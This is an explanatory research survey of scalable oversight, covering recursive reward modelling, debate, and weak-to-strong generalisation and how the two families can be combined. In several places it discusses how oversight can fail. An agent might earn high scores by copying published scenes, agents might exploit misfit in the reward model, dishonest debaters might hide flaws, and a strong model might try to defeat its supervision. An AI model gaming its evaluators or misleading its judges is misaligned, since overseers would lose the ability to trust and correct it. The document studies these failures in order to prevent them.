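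Iterated amplification has a requirement that sounds weaker, that H and several copies of X do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argue that the division of labour can be wasteful, because X still has something to learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one. But X must train on the sub-questions as well as the questions people care about, or it will answer the sub-questions poorly.

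The parts must also cover everything that matters. Suppose agent 1 reports on plot, character, grammar and prose, but nobody checks whether the text is original. Copying scenes from published novels would then be an effective strategy, because the copied scenes would earn good reports on every aspect the user considers, and reward model 2 would learn to score them highly.

Leike and colleagues suggest using the method on this problem too. One agent proposes how to divide the evaluation, and another criticises the proposal by naming aspects it leaves out. The user can probably tell whether a suggested omission matters, but she still can't tell whether the finished list is complete, so the remedy depends on the critic thinking of originality when she did not. They also mention learning from real-world outcomes, which would catch some omissions that everyone had missed but can be very slow.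 In the public transport example, Christiano and colleagues assume a ten-year wait for each new piece of evidence.

### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next agent. If the errors stay within bounds, they say, one can argue that the whole chain is aligned in the way that mathematicians prove statements about all the natural numbers, by induction. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

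- **Base case.** Agent 1 does what the user intends, because she could judge its work herself.
- **Inductive step.** If agent k − 1 does what she intends, she judges agent k's work reliably with its help. The new reward model therefore captures her intentions, and agent k learns to follow them.

If both hold, every agent in the chain does what she intends, however far its work lies beyond what she could judge alone.

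As stated, the inductive step treats alignment as all or nothing, and no trained agent is perfect. Let e(k) be the share of cases in which agent k's work goes against the user's intentions, and let ε be the largest share she can accept. The step then has to be:

if e(k − 1) ≤ ε, then e(k) ≤ ε

The same ε must appear on both sides. If the developers can show only that each agent is at most slightly worse than its helper, the guarantee becomes weaker for agents further up.

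One reason to doubt the stronger statement is that every level adds its own errors. The user misreads some reports, the reward model fits her judgements imperfectly, and the agent learns to exploit the misfit. Something must therefore remove inherited errors at least as fast as new ones appear. Leike and colleagues suggest investigating whether it would help to use several agents in place of one, or to train agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Even a low average error rate might not be enough, because agent k trains to score highly and so will tend to produce work that its judge overrates.

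The damage a helper's mistake does depends on how the parts combine. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study this using a debate protocol in which one model splits a claim into parts, and its opponent either contests a part or objects that the split is too fragile. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first model lists two thirds of them as supporting the claim. If the claim is false, fewer than half support it, so at least a quarter of the listed papers do not belong there. Checking one listed paper at random exposes the model at least 25% of the time, and ten random checks expose it about 94% of the time. But if the model lists only 50 of the 99, a single wrong entry would reverse the verdict. The opponent might have to check all 50 to find it, so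 a model that offers a split this fragile loses the debate.

Many safety checks are fragile in this sense. The claim that no function in a program has a security hole is false if even one does, so a single mistaken report can make the whole verdict wrong. Random checks would probably miss the hole, but a helper that knows where it is can point to it.

In his comments on Vika's post, Christiano divided the inductive step for iterated amplification into two claims. The first is that combining copies of an aligned agent gives an aligned team. The second is that training a new agent on the team's work gives an aligned agent, which he expected only if the team is smart enough relative to the new agent. He thought each problem looked easier than the original, but expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

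*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests that a chain of two or three levels might be enough for models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. The post describes the compute figure as a rough educated guess. If it is about right, errors would have to stay within bounds for only a few steps, rather than for any number of steps as in a proof by induction.

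### The analogy with complexity theory

Leike and colleagues argue that extra levels can greatly extend what a limited judge can supervise, using an analogy from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding it may take far longer.

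Ordinary reward modelling corresponds to NP. The agent proposes some x, and the user applies a test, φ:

∃x φ(x), or "some x passes the test"

A second level of recursion adds another kind of requirement:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "some x passes the test for every y"

Suppose x is a plan for a city's bus network, and buses must still reach every district when any ten of the city's 1,000 roads are closed. The user can easily check any one set of closures, y, but cannot check all of the more than 10²³ possible sets. In recursive reward modelling, agent 2 proposes the network and agent 1 picks the closures it predicts will do the most damage. The user trains agent 1 by judging whether those closures really are a problem, and trains agent 2 by judging the network in light of them. If agent 1 always finds a damaging set when one exists, the user only has to check the set it picks to learn whether the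 network withstands all of them.

It is very hard for an unaided judge to certify that a road map contains no round trip through every town. If she has an opponent who would find such a trip if there were one, she only has to check what the opponent produces.

Objections can also mislead, so further levels let agents answer them. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A user who heard only the objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason.

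If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. One debater states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test whether that number is prime.

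Leike and colleagues draw two encouraging conclusions from the analogy, though neither is strong evidence about people. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which fits the assumption that judging is often easier than producing. And almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating "some" and "every" clauses, so recursion might work for a very wide range of tasks. But if P and NP differ, this means only that some problems are easier to check than to solve, and the work people want from AI may or may not be among them.

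The analogy also assumes perfect play. The step from one y to every y fails if agent 1 overlooks the closures that matter. Christiano calls the analogy loose because training does not find the best possible answer at each level. Li and colleagues describe how imperfect play made earlier debate protocols fail, because a dishonest debater could quickly produce an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent could not find in reasonable time.

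The theory replaces the human judge with something much simpler. Irving and colleagues use an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, which applies the test exactly and cannot be tired, flattered or confused. Li and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed answer to each question. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs under this assumption, and conclude that further progress requires a different model of human judgement. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of times the judge must consult the debate grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This reduces the judge's work, but it leaves an unreliable judge few chances to correct a mistake.

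Irving and colleagues acknowledge that these are only analogies, and that whether debate works with people is an empirical question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's argument that debate is useful only if the judge has some minimum level of ability, and calls for experiments to find out whether people reach it.

Wei Dai raised a related objection in the comments on Vika's post. People's judgement is known to be sound only in a narrow range of situations, and a very capable AI could quickly take them outside that range. An agent could then satisfy its judge and still do something the judge would have rejected under better conditions. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the proposal, which focuses on aligning one agent with one user. Wei Dai replied that even this goal is hard to define without an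 account of when the user's judgement fails.

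## The case for combining the two

Decomposed oversight fails when a piece of work is too hard for a person to judge and too small to split further. Weak-to-strong supervision can still be used on such work because its labels only have to be partly right, but it did poorly on human preferences in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Each method might help where the other is weak. Leike argues in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that either method would be enough alone if it worked perfectly, but he expects to use both in practice.

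### How much to judge, and what to strengthen

Weak-to-strong supervision and decomposed oversight involve two separate choices. One is how much of the work the supervisor judges at a time. The other is whether the extra accuracy should come from helping the supervisor or from the student's generalisation. Saying only that the supervisor judges whole answers in weak-to-strong supervision and small pieces in decomposed oversight merges these choices. The table shows their four combinations for a person checking a large code change.

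| | She judges the whole change | She judges single parts or steps |
|---|---|---|
| **The student generalises beyond her labels** | She labels changes as acceptable or not, with mistakes, and a stronger model trains on the labels. | She labels each step of the model's reasoning as right or wrong, with mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. |
| **Helpers make her labels better** | A critic lists suspected faults, and she then gives one verdict on the whole change. | Helpers report on separate functions, and she combines the reports into a verdict, as in recursive reward modelling. |

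Feedback on each step of a solution is called *process supervision*, and feedback on the final result alone is *outcome supervision*. Neither term describes how accurate the feedback is. A person who misjudges a quarter of the steps in a proof is giving process supervision, but she is still a weak supervisor. A supervisor can also get help without anyone splitting the work. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic argued for or against a proposed program or puzzle solution, and a weaker model then judged the whole solution.

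If a method with assisted, step-by-step labels beats one with unaided labels on whole answers in an experiment, the improvement may come from the smaller pieces or from the assistance.

### Ways to join them

Leike lists eight combinations in his post. They come down to five ideas:

- People compare answers or judge debates with AI help, and a strong model learns from their judgements by weak-to-strong techniques.
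- Developers split a task repeatedly until they can split it no further, and a weak-to-strong reward model supervises the smallest tasks.
- Developers apply one method to a model that they trained with the other. For example, a weak-to-strong model could become an assistant in an oversight scheme.
- Developers use oversight wherever people can judge with help. They rely on generalisation where judging is no easier than producing, where labels are very scarce, or where the model meets unfamiliar situations after release.
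- Developers train a model with one method and check it with the other.

The last idea relies least on weak-to-strong generalisation. Leike says he dislikes trusting generalisation on tasks nobody can check, but a weak-to-strong reward model could still score the work of a model trained under oversight. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and people know which work to check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods may have started from the same raters' labels and could then share those raters' blind spots.

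Ansh wants researchers to treat the two families as a single research direction. He thinks anyone who develops a method from one family should also compare it with methods from the other or with a hybrid. His post includes two hybrids of his own, each developing one of Leike's ideas in more detail.

### Assisted preferences for a strong reward model

Ansh's first hybrid changes how ordinary preference training collects comparisons and how it trains the reward model on them. A model writes two replies, and the human rater may ask the same model to criticise both before she picks the better one and records how confident she is. The reward model then trains either on only the comparisons she was confident about, or on all of them with a confidence loss like Burns and colleagues'. In Leike's version, developers use their most powerful model as the reward model and then train their agents with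 it.

Rearranging the definition of PGR shows what the assistance is worth:

student = (1 − PGR) × supervisor + PGR × ceiling

If PGR stays the same, each point of accuracy the rater gains raises the student's accuracy by (1 − PGR) points. Suppose the rater picks the better code change 65% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with a critic, and the strong ceiling is 90%. With a PGR of 0.1, roughly what Burns and colleagues found for reward models, the critic raises the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 76.5%. With a PGR of 0.8, it raises it only from 85% to 87%. Assistance therefore helps most where generalisation is poor, which is probably the best argument for using both methods on preferences.

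However, PGR may change, because the critic affects which mistakes the rater makes as well as how many. She may stop missing the deleted instruction in a code change but start to accept a wrong explanation that sounds expert. If the critic is a copy of the student, the student may accept that explanation too, and would then be unlikely to generalise past the error. The confidence filter could make this worse, because a persuasive critique makes the rater more confident whether or not it is right.

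### Splitting down to tasks that cannot be split

Leike's second idea uses generalisation only at the bottom of the hierarchy. A million-line code change might be split into questions as small as whether one line can release memory that another line still uses. Splitting such a question further would not help, so a person must answer it directly, even if she sometimes gets it wrong. A strong reward model learns from her judgements on many such questions and, if it generalises well, evaluates the answers more accurately than she would.

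Small gains in accuracy on individual questions can make a verdict much more reliable. If a verdict depends on 20 of these questions and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 20 are right 36% of the time. If generalisation halves the error rate to 2.5%, all 20 are right 60% of the time. But errors are often correlated. If she misunderstands how the new language handles debugging checks, she will misjudge every question that involves one, and a reward model that learns her misunderstanding will reproduce the error throughout the program.

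The hybrid also makes generalisation easier to test. Nobody can tell whether a million-line change is entirely correct, but an expert might answer a few hundred of the small questions at great expense, and developers could compare the reward model's judgments with those answers.

Ansh's second hybrid changes iterated amplification in two ways. The model that learns from the team's answers is stronger than the copies in the team, and developers add noise to those answers, in the hope that the model will learn something more robust than a simulation of the team. His post doesn't report a test of this.

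*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) relies on generalisation at the opposite end of the process, when the parts are combined. In this proposal, a very capable planner splits a task, a human-level model solves and judges the parts, and the planner assembles the result. The planner's reward is the sum of the scores for the parts plus a score from an automatic check of the whole. Nobody judges whether the assembled result is what people wanted. Mai and colleagues assume that if the parts are judged well, the planner will learn to combine them well, which they call *part-to-complete generalisation*.

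Their own example shows how it can fail. An agent must book one restaurant that suits a whole group, using three harmless functions that ask for a person's preferences, find a restaurant everyone likes and book a table. Called in that order, they do what the group wants. But the agent could also book a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and then look for one that suits them all. Both versions produce a suitable booking, so a check for one might pass both.

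Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner may combine parts, keeping the parts close to the limit of human-level understanding so that less of the logic is in how they are combined, and having the human-level model judge a summary of the whole. They have not run an experiment, and they assume an automatic check is available, which is a large assumption for tasks that people cannot judge.

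### Better labels from an assisted supervisor

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, tested a simple form of the combination on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor, a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, judged whether a proposed answer was correct. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a separate copy of it, with no extra training, helped the supervisor. In one version, the helper wrote background notes on the question. In another, two copies of the helper argued for and against the answer over three rounds. The student then trained on 5,000 of the supervisor's labels.

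| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background notes | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background notes, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, first round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, third round | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from generalisation. The student was already 15 points more accurate than its unaided supervisor, and the background notes added another 2.2 points. That is a modest gain, since the test has about 2,000 items and each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The notes had improved the labels by 7.3 points, so less than a third of that gain reached the student. A constant PGR of about 0.7 would produce this pattern, but nobody can calculate the real figure because Sang and colleagues' comparison has no strong ceiling. I expect a similar result whenever the helper is a copy of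 the student, because the notes then contain facts the student already has.

Debate made the labels worse. Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters were not good enough at following instructions and that the small supervisor could not handle the long exchange. For example, the supervisor alone correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to "organic chemistry is the study of the chemistry of what?", but accepted it after reading the debate.

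Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report the opposite result on the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' benchmark. The main difference in design is that their weak model saw the debates while it trained on correct labels, so it could learn which arguments to trust. They also combined several weak models, which helped with long arguments. A person judging debates would need similar practice on questions with known answers, and the practice would help only if misleading arguments look much the same on questions without known answers.

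More accurate labels do not always produce a better student. In another of Sang and colleagues' experiments, combining 17 small GPT-2 models raised label accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student's accuracy stayed at 68.2%.

Helpers can also divide up the evaluation. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025), the strong model drafts a small decision tree for each example, and the weak model picks the informative points in the tree and bases its label on them. Li et al. report that this works on six preference datasets.

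### Step-level judges on harder problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) kept the labels reliable and had the student generalise to harder problems. They used competition mathematics problems rated 1 to 5 for difficulty. A reward model learned, partly from human labels, to judge single steps of solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3. It then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, for which the training included no solutions or answers.

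The gains from reinforcement learning were large on easy problems and small on hard ones. With the human step labels, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 28.2% on easy problems and 12.2% on hard ones. Reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards only for correct final answers, brought it to 42.0% and 14.1%. Adding the step-level judge and the hard problems brought it to 45.4% and 14.9%. The judge therefore accounts for at most 0.8 points of the gain on hard problems, or about two of the roughly 260 hard problems in the test. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training based on accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems, so some correct answers to hard problems influenced the result.

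The judge was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem, then picked the answer whose solutions had the highest total score from the judge. This beat a plain majority vote, by a wider margin on the harder problems. They conclude that judges generalise from easy problems to hard ones better than the models that write the solutions do.

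Splitting the work into steps may not be essential to that result. In a programming test, the reward model was trained only on introductory problems and only on whether whole programs were correct. When it picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model, 10.7% of its picks on the harder interview-level problems were fully correct, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. Step labels did help in mathematics, where a judge trained on both human step labels and final answers did better than a judge trained on either alone.

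Ansh would rather have models generalise across subjects than across levels of difficulty. He suspects people can judge some fields well because they have put more work into them, not necessarily because those fields are easier. For example, designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research. Developers could then give a model strong supervision on cryptography and hope its good behaviour carries over to safety research. He thinks this is probably easier than generalising to harder tasks, though far from guaranteed.

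### Weak critics for strong models

A weak supervisor might also give useful advice on an answer it cannot judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic could point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needed checking without having to find the right answer itself.

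With critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Much of the IFEval gain may come from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues also gave the model critiques selected because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Over 16 attempts, the model solved 77.8% of the IFEval items at least once without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with these harmful ones. The experiment did not test revision without a critique, which would have separated the effect of revising from the effect of the critique's content. On GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques removed the whole gain, so their content did matter there.

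Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after reading a critique. Its average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted to the end of training. On 121 other GPQA questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and then fell back to 39.3%. But they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, and checking this required the correct answers. The result shows that weak advice can help train a strong model when a reliable filter is available, but not that the weak critic could have supervised the model without the filter. The training experiments also include no student trained on weak labels for comparison.

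### One test for both families

Ansh proposes comparing the two families with sandwiching experiments in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. The weak model may train on some correct labels for the task, but no other model may. Researchers can otherwise use any method to get the best performance from the strong model, and they score every method on the same scale using the hidden answers. This test assumes that the strong model is not trying to defeat the supervision, and Ansh proposes a separate adversarial test for models that might be.

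He also explains why such comparisons were rare when he wrote. Assistance helps only a supervisor that can follow instructions and understand arguments, whereas generalisation is most interesting when the supervisor is far weaker than the student. In 2023, models were barely capable of taking part in oversight, so a supervisor that could take part was not far behind the best student. Burns and colleagues' GPT-2-level supervisor was far enough behind GPT-4 to make generalisation interesting, but it could not have used a critique. Sang and colleagues had the same problem. They tested combined labels with GPT-2 models, switched to a chat model when they needed a supervisor that could read notes, and found that even this model could not follow a debate.

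This obstacle is now much smaller. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge could solve 12.5% of a set of abstract puzzles by itself and the model it judged could solve 62.5%, yet a critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts. Researchers can also weaken a capable judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) included a judge that could not reason at length before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. This judge could still read a debate but was unlikely to solve the problems itself, and it gained more from extra rounds of debate than the ordinary judge.

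Sang and colleagues' results include a small direct comparison of the two methods. On the same questions, assistance alone produced labels that were 74.9% accurate, generalisation alone produced a student that was 82.6% accurate, and the two together reached 84.8%. Generalisation did clearly better than assistance, but the test favoured it. The questions covered school science, the kind of knowledge that a large model picks up in pretraining, while the helper had no training in how to help and nobody split the questions into parts. A fairer comparison would train the helpers and use preferences or long pieces of work, where Burns and colleagues' method did badly or has not been tried. Elasky and colleagues' experiments could supply the assistance half of that comparison, since they measured how accurate the assisted labels were but did not train a student on them.

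For tasks without known answers, Leike suggested in his 2024 talk that researchers take a model's response and deliberately add a flaw to it. They may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is most likely worse, so the pair has a label they can trust. An assisted judge and a weak-to-strong reward model could then both try to pick the original. Leike warned that the result depends heavily on which flaws the researchers choose, and that it is hard to make them resemble the mistakes a model would make on its own.

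## When a strong model copies its supervisor's mistakes

A student trained on flawed labels may learn to predict its supervisor's labels instead of learning the task. The case for weak-to-strong supervision depends on how much students copy their supervisors and why.

### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues found that in reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy rose at first and then fell well before it had finished its first pass through the training data. The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any comparison twice. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of training. Students also overfit to the supervisor on the language tasks. Stopping each of those runs at its most accurate point would have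 raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

Another sign of copying is *agreement*, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. A student that knew every answer would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than that. On yes-or-no questions, let w be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and e the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats:

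agreement = w × c + (1 − w) × e

accuracy = w × c + (1 − w) × (1 − e)

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the supervisor is right 70% of the time. If the student repeats 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, the student is 78.5% accurate, even though it has copied most of the supervisor's mistakes. It agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time. A student's accuracy exceeds its agreement only when it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's wrong answers. Burns and colleagues saw this in a handful of language settings with the confidence loss, which lets a student keep an answer that contradicts the supervisor's label.

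Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, which is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data. The result may be the most encouraging in their study, but whether it would hold with human supervisors depends on why those errors were hard to fit.

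### Which mistakes a student copies

Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they could control. They trained both supervisor and student as linear classifiers on a medium-sized model's internal features for the SciQ science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student barely improved on the supervisor. The researchers then made labels as accurate as the supervisor's by randomly flipping some of the correct answers, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student removed these random errors but kept the supervisor's own, so it ended up close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

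Random errors in a supervisor's labels cancel out across similar questions. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the majority label among 11 similar questions is right 92% of the time, and among 101 it is almost always right. But a model learns a consistent error more easily with every label that repeats it.

The researchers also trained the language-task students on several sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different mistakes. One set had the small model's own errors, another had random errors, and others had errors on the longest questions, the shortest ones, or the ones that a well-trained strong model found easiest or hardest. PGR varied widely between the sets, so the accuracy of the labels is a poor guide to how good the student will be. Students learned to get the longest questions wrong much faster than they learned to copy a small model's errors. When the errors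 were random, students often improved throughout training.

In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct, so the student could match every label by reading that sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so the average is consistent with no gain, though several tasks did improve. The students had the same pretraining as before and presumably knew as much, but that knowledge was not enough once the supervisor's answer was easier to find than the right one.

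### A guarantee based on disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to match it. Their theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number, and it measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Then:

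student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point, and the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. The predictions that the student can produce form a region. The theorem assumes that this region contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the supervisor. Because the region is convex, the student could move a little way straight towards the truth without leaving it. If that brought the student closer to the supervisor, it would not have been at the nearest point, so the angle at the student between the directions of the truth and the supervisor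 must be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth, which is the inequality above.

Convexity holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network, but Burns and colleagues retrained whole networks in their main experiments. This difference may not matter much in practice, since Charikar and colleagues also simulated three kinds of student for which convexity fails, and the gain still matched the misfit.

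The assumption that the student can represent the truth is much more demanding. A second version of the theorem allows the student's best possible predictions to have a small error, ε, but adds penalties to the bound. One penalty in the proof is 2√(ε × supervisor's error). With an ε of just 0.01 and a supervisor's error of 0.20, this penalty is about 0.09, which is more than the guaranteed gain of 0.05. The student may still improve, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The penalties also appeared in real data. Charikar and colleagues used small models to supervise a larger one at predicting the properties of molecules, and overall the gain followed the misfit closely. But on one dataset, with the largest supervisor, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible for an error, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

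They also ran their simulations with the better model supervising the worse one. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. Without correct answers, a developer who sees a misfit of 0.05 cannot tell whether the student has gained or lost accuracy. To interpret it as a gain, she must already know that the student's representation of the task is better than the supervisor's, which is much of what she wanted to find out on a task nobody can check.

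Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. It also replaces convexity with mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the argument to KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. These losses score the model's probabilities, so a student can lower its loss by becoming better calibrated without getting more answers right.

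The theorem is of little use for understanding how the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes affects the student. Charikar and colleagues point out that under their assumptions any misfit moves the student towards the truth, so the differences that Burns and colleagues found between equally accurate labels do not arise. The theorem also does not justify creating disagreement by other means, such as early stopping or the confidence loss, because it applies to a student that has matched its supervisor as closely as it can, and these methods deliberately prevent that.

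### Errors that do not fit their surroundings

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study classification and take account of where the mistakes fall. Suppose a crude rule labels a film review favourable if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", unfavourable if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. A warm review that mentions a horrible villain gets the wrong label, but a paraphrase that calls the acting incredible gets the right one. If a student that treats paraphrases alike copies the mistake on the original, it also gets the paraphrase wrong and contradicts that label. Copying the error therefore makes the student fit the labels worse overall.

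Lang and colleagues call the necessary property *expansion*. Take any sufficiently large share of the correctly labelled examples in a class. Their neighbours, here their paraphrases, must include more than c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. If α is the share of labels in the class that are wrong, and the student always treats neighbours alike, then:

student's error ≤ its disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 1.5c)

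Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 15% of all the labels. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11, so it must have corrected some labels. If c is 0.3, the limit is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26, which is above the labels' own error rate and so doesn't guarantee any improvement. The limit is higher still if the student sometimes treats neighbours differently. A companion theorem covers examples without labels, which the student can get right if they have enough labelled neighbours.

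Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews, using the rule above. Their student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences. The student's errors in the table are the worst from five training runs.

| True class of the review | Measured c | Labels that are wrong | Limit on the student's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
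|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Favourable | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's wrong labels on unfavourable reviews but was slightly less accurate than the rule on favourable ones, which is consistent with the limits. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule could not label. The choice of student also matters. Lang and colleagues note that a classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly from two words, and would then learn nothing else.

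This is one dataset and one crude rule, but the theory did distinguish the class where correction happened from the one where it didn't. The theory would be hard to use on a task without ground truth, because measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong. It also assumes that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong and that correct labels surround the mistakes. A misconception violates the second assumption. The contractor who misunderstands debugging checks will also misjudge every reworded version of the faulty code, so the labels near her mistake will be wrong too.

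Neither theory covers a student that can predict its supervisor well. Under the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues, such a student would have no misfit and so no guaranteed gain. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the student could learn exactly which paraphrases the supervisor gets wrong and treat them differently from their neighbours, which would weaken the bound.

### Models that make the same mistakes

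If a student shares its supervisor's blind spots from the start, training has nothing to correct them with. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

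Two models that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means the mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance. On multiple-choice questions, κ uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

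Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak-to-strong training on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. Goel and colleagues think this is because each model has knowledge the other lacks. If so, the supervisor does more than bring out knowledge the student already has, and a student that combined both models' knowledge could exceed the strong ceiling that Burns and colleagues used. However, the evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that replacing a supervisor with an equally accurate but less similar one would produce a better student.

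Goel and colleagues also find that the mistakes of leading models become more similar as the models become more capable, which is a problem for plans to use one AI model to supervise another. In a separate experiment, all nine judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A supervisor with this bias would approve the errors it shares with its student and pass them on.

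A human supervisor's mistakes may overlap less with the student's than another model's would, which on this evidence should help. But CAPA measures only whether the student makes the same mistakes as its supervisor, not whether it can predict them. A strong chess player rarely makes a beginner's blunders but can often predict them. Similarly, a strong model could learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors even if it would not make them on its own.

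### Human mistakes may be easier to predict

Burns and colleagues list the ease of imitating the supervisor as one of two main differences between their experiments and the situation they care about. Future models will probably learn from huge amounts of human writing and will be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable training in predicting small language models. Larger students may therefore have copied fewer mistakes because those mistakes were unfamiliar. With human supervisors the trend could reverse, since a larger model is likely to be better at predicting people.

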